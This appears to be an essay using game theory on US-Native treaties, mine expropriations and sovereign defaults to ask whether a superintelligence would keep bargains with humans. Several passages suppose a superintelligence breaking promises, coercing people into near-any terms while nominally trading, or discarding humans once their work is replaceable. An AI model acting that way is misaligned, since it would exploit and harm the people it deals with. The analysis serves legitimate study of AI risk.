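| Foreign mines and oil fields | The mine and its output | Taxes, expertise and new investment | What the government could earn by running the mine itself |
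| Loans to governments | The unpaid debt | Credit in bad years | Dearer credit, or none, for some years |

Historians can sometimes put a figure on A, but hardly ever on g.

### Treaties and the cost of war

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, treat each dispute over land as a choice between fighting and negotiating. In Candela and Geloso's *Trade or raid* (2020), a side does better by negotiating if the cost of war exceeds the gains from war plus the cost of negotiating. This comparison does not include patience. For example, if war would cost 60 and bring in 40, and negotiating costs 10, the side is 10 better off negotiating.

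Settlers and Native nations mostly negotiated at first. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney's summary of Anderson and McChesney's figures. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The number of battles soared after the Civil War, and Congress banned new treaties in 1871.

Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army, which the United States built up in the Mexican War of the 1840s and expanded in the Civil War. Before then, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. An army moved the cost to taxpayers and gave officers a personal interest in war. Suppose land is worth 100 to settlers and a war for it costs 150. Settlers who pay for the war themselves lose 50, but if taxpayers share the cost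 and the settlers pay a tenth, they gain 85. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* gives another reason. Eastern nations farmed land with recognised boundaries, while Plains nations followed the bison, so it was harder to establish who could sell what on the Plains.

Candela and Geloso test the argument about costs using the case of French settlers in what are now Nova Scotia and New Brunswick. These Acadians and their Mi'kmaq neighbours lived in peace for more than a century, although much of the land was good for farming. No government would fight for the Acadians or tax them much, and both peoples made decisions by consensus, so nobody could start a war at others' expense. By contrast, France sent about 1,200 soldiers to Quebec in 1665, when the colony had 3,215 people. The soldiers fought the Mohawks, and French taxpayers paid for it. The peace in Acadia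 ended in 1755, when British forces deported most of the Acadians.

The army cannot explain everything, because treaty terms worsened before it grew. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) describes a computer analysis that rated the wording of about 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 on a scale from lenient to harsh. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger relative to the nations it dealt with, and the ban of 1871 made little difference.

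The number of treaties is also a poor measure of how well the United States kept its promises, since many treaties transferred land. American Indian magazine's *1871* reports that treaty-making peaked in the 1860s, when the Senate ratified 59 of the roughly 368 treaties. Native nations could lose a great deal in a decade with many treaties.

### Why the United States bought land at all

American leaders had practical reasons to prefer buying Native land to fighting for it. *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (Kades 2000) quotes George Washington's advice to Congress in 1783 that land "can be had by purchase at less expense" than by war. Henry Knox, the Secretary of War, made the same comparison in 1790. They had good grounds for caution, since in a war in 1676 Native forces destroyed or damaged more than half the towns of Plymouth Colony, and one in twelve of its adult men died in the fighting.

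These leaders feared the losses they would suffer in a war, not an end to trade. Those losses were so great that A was small or negative after deducting them, so the United States would keep the peace however impatient it was. Once it could win with few losses, A became large, and only trade and the remaining losses deterred it from fighting.

By then trade was worth little to people who wanted to farm. Kades suggests that this is why the French, who mainly traded furs and depended on skilled Native trappers, had more peaceful relations with Native nations than the British, who cleared forests for agriculture. Farmland also goes on producing after it is seized, so greater patience could favour war. Suppose that the fur trade brings 3 a year, the same land would bring 10 as farmland, and a war costs 100 once. War is worthwhile if the extra 7 a year is worth more than 100, which requires a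 discount factor above 0.93. If an army cuts the cost to 20, the threshold falls to 0.65.

Treaties often failed after they were signed. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay against federal policy, describes how the Santee Sioux in Minnesota sold 24 million acres in 1851 for $1.41 million. They received a price of about 6 cents an acre, when the government charged settlers at least $1.25. The government then failed to pay what it owed. The Santee had already given up the land, so they had nothing left to withhold. After a crop failure in 1862 they went to war and lost within about a month, and the government hanged 38 of them.

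The risk of losing other countries' trust did not prevent such breaches either. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that European powers did not have spotless reputations to protect, and that breaking promises to Native nations did little harm to their dealings with one another. Rival superintelligences might likewise give little weight to one another's broken promises to humans.

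### Objections to a choice between raid and trade

Kades calls the choice between raiding and trading a "false dichotomy". In Kades's account, the United States bought land cheaply by combining purchase with bribery, fraud and threats. Settlers also spread disease and killed the game that Native people lived on, which weakened nations before negotiations began. After the Supreme Court decided *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), private buyers could not get good title to Native land, so a nation could not look for a better offer.

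*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models this coercion. The settlers choose how much violence to use, the Native nation chooses how much to resist, the settlers then offer a price, and the nation accepts it or fights. The settlers use violence to lower the price even when the two sides reach a deal, so sales that avoided war may not have been voluntary. A superintelligence could likewise keep trading with people while putting them in a position where they had to accept almost any terms, and under the grim-trigger condition this would count as keeping the bargain.

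Scholars also disagree about why the United States bought Native land. Felix Cohen, who founded the academic study of American Indian law, saw respect for property in the fact that the country kept buying land even when its population east of the Mississippi was at least twenty times the Native population there. Kades replies that driving people off would still have been expensive, and that the government would have been more brutal if brutality had been cheaper. Both explanations predict purchases while war is expensive, but only Kades's predicts harsher treatment once war becomes cheap. The harsher terms and rising number of battles favour his explanation.

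Ideas also contributed to the ban on treaties, which American Indian magazine traces to a post-war belief that a unified nation could not contain independent ones, and to contempt for Native societies. Ely Parker, a Tonawanda Seneca and then Commissioner of Indian Affairs, argued that a treaty needs two powers, each with "sufficient authority and force to compel a compliance". The grim-trigger condition has a similar premise, that a promise is only as reliable as the penalty for breaking it, but Parker used his to argue against making any promises to the weak.

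The United States was also not a single player with one set of payoffs. In the 1780s the army evicted settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to Native nations, and more settlers came. A government may want to keep a bargain but be unable to make its own citizens respect it. A superintelligence with firm control over its copies would not have this problem.

### Mines that cannot be moved

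A company that has not yet built a mine can invest elsewhere, so a government that wants the mine has to offer good terms. Once the company has built the mine and found ore, it cannot move the mine, and the government can demand more or seize the mine. The economist Raymond Vernon named this pattern the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971).

In the formula, building the mine raises T, and the government's growing expertise raises P. Suppose a mine earns 100 a year and the government collects 40 of it in tax. If the government seizes the mine, it gets the full 100 in the first year, but only 30 a year once the company's engineers have left. The patience threshold is (100 − 40)/(100 − 30), or about 0.86. If the government's own engineers could run the mine well enough to earn 38 a year, the threshold would be about 0.97. If they could run it well enough to earn 40, no amount of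 patience would protect the company.

Seizures became common. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, counts 598 acts of expropriation in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. An act can cover any number of firms in one industry, country and year, so the seizure of 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka could count as one. The number of acts peaked in the 1970s and fell sharply in the early 1980s.

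A few governments carried out most of the seizures. Of the more than 300 that held power in those countries, 28 carried out 374 of the acts, or about 13 each, while the others averaged fewer than one. Kennedy finds that most of the 28 came to power through a coup, a revolution or a violent struggle for independence, in countries where resentment of foreign control was strong. The grim-trigger formula assumes that the player who makes a promise is the one who later decides whether to keep it, but many of these rulers saw their predecessors' contracts as illegitimate and not as promises of their own.

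The size of what governments could take still made a difference. Kennedy compares Salvador Allende of Chile, who expropriated on a large scale, with three leaders in Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil who were also drawn to state ownership. Foreign companies dominated Chile's copper industry, while in the other three countries the state had already nationalised such industries or foreigners had never dominated them. This fits the condition, since the amount that could be taken, A, was large only in Chile, although Kennedy attributes the difference to political reactions to foreign dependence.

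The later decline is weaker evidence for it. Kennedy lists four reasons that the political scientist Stephen Kobrin gave:

- Governments had already nationalised nearly all the mining and oil industries by 1976.
- Colonial rule had become a more distant memory.
- Officials had learned to regulate foreign companies, so they no longer had to own them.
- The oil shocks and rising debts made governments need foreign capital more.

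Only the last of these explanations is that governments held back because they had more to lose. The first is that there was little left to take. The third resembles the choice in Henry Thompson's model, where a superintelligence taxes people because taxing yields more than stealing.

Kennedy feared that heavy debts and renewed foreign control would bring the seizures back. Minor (1994) found that seizures kept declining through 1992, and noted that many countries had begun to protect foreign investors from expropriation and to sell off state companies. Governments that want more investment have a large g, but treaties that let companies take governments to international arbitration also add a legal penalty. People would have no such penalty against a superintelligence.

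### Starting small

Companies can reduce a government's temptation to seize their output by investing slowly. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall, in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1994), model a company and a government that cannot make binding promises to each other. The company invests less than the efficient amount at first and more as time passes, and the government receives its share late. The government would lose these later payments by seizing the output, so larger investments become safe.

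Suppose the government has a δ of 0.9 and can seize one year's output, after which the company never invests again. The project will eventually produce 100 a year. The company must then pay the government 10 a year to deter seizure, because 10 a year forever is worth 100. A year earlier, the company can pay nothing and still safely produce 90, because the government values its position the following year at 90. The year before that, the company can safely produce 81. Counting back ten years gives a starting output of about 35, which then grows by 11% a year.

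People could use this method with a superintelligence, but only for assets they have not yet built. The method also works only if the superintelligence expects its benefit from cooperation to grow, but several of the models described earlier predict that its benefit from human work will shrink.

### How long lenders stay away

Lenders eventually lend again to governments that default, whereas grim trigger would shut them out of credit forever. Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch studied 180 debt restructurings in 68 countries from 1970 to 2010 in *Sovereign Defaults* (2013). Lenders lost an average of 37% of what they were owed. Governments then waited roughly five years before they could borrow abroad again, and about seven before they had full access. Those that had imposed larger losses waited longer and paid higher interest afterwards.

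A five-year punishment is much weaker than a permanent one. At a δ of 0.95, losing credit forever costs 19 times its yearly value, while losing it for five years costs 4.3 times its yearly value. Suppose a government owes 40% of a year's national output and cancels 37% of the debt, saving about 15% of output. Permanent exclusion would deter this if access to credit were worth at least 0.8% of output a year, but five years of exclusion would deter it only if access were worth at least 3.4%.

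Higher interest rates add little to the cost of defaulting. In *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (2009), Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza estimate that a default raises a government's borrowing cost by about 4 percentage points in the first year and 2.5 in the second, with no clear effect after that. Even if the government in the example paid these higher rates on all its remaining debt, the extra interest would come to about 1.6% of output, far less than the 15% it saved by defaulting.

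Governments nevertheless repay most of the time, so they must have other reasons. Borensztein and Panizza find that after a default, ruling parties lost an average of 16 percentage points of the vote and economic growth fell briefly. Lenders can also sue. Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2021), in *Sovereign Defaults in Court*, report that lawsuits accompanied about 5% of restructurings in the 1980s and about half in recent years. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, American courts eventually barred it from paying creditors who had accepted a reduced sum unless it also paid those who had refused. Argentina settled in 2016. This fits Bulow and Rogoff's argument that direct penalties, not the loss of future credit, make lending possible.

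These estimates probably understate the cost of default, because they come from governments that chose to default or could not avoid it. Governments that would have been ruined by losing credit had more reason to repay, so they do not appear among the defaulters.

### Estimating patience from what rulers did

None of these studies measures how patient a ruler was, and we cannot work it out from the ruler's choices. If a government seizes the mine in the earlier example, its δ might be below 0.86, or it might be very patient and expect to earn 45 a year by running the mine itself. A historian who does not know what the government expected cannot tell which. Repayment is no more informative, because a government that repays its lenders may be patient, afraid of the courts or worried about the next election.

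Rulers' short time in office does not explain the mass expropriations well. Kennedy finds that they usually came after a leader had consolidated power with the army's support, and that rulers who were struggling to survive seldom attempted them. In theory, a short time in office does weaken the incentive to keep a promise. A 20% chance of losing power each year would hold a ruler's effective δ to 0.8 at most, too low to protect the mine. Candela and Geloso also note that rulers who break a promise leave part of the lost trust for their successors to deal with. A superintelligence with no elections or successors would bear the whole loss of future trade itself, which favours the bargain if that trade is worth more than what it could seize.

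Governments also could not easily replace the engineers and market access that foreign companies brought, or the money that lenders provided after a bad harvest. Native nations had this advantage while traders needed their furs and colonial armies needed them as allies, but they lost it when they faced farmers and railway companies who wanted only the land. People whose work a superintelligence could do with its own machines would be in a similar position, except that the settlers had at least needed Native nations as trading partners at the start.
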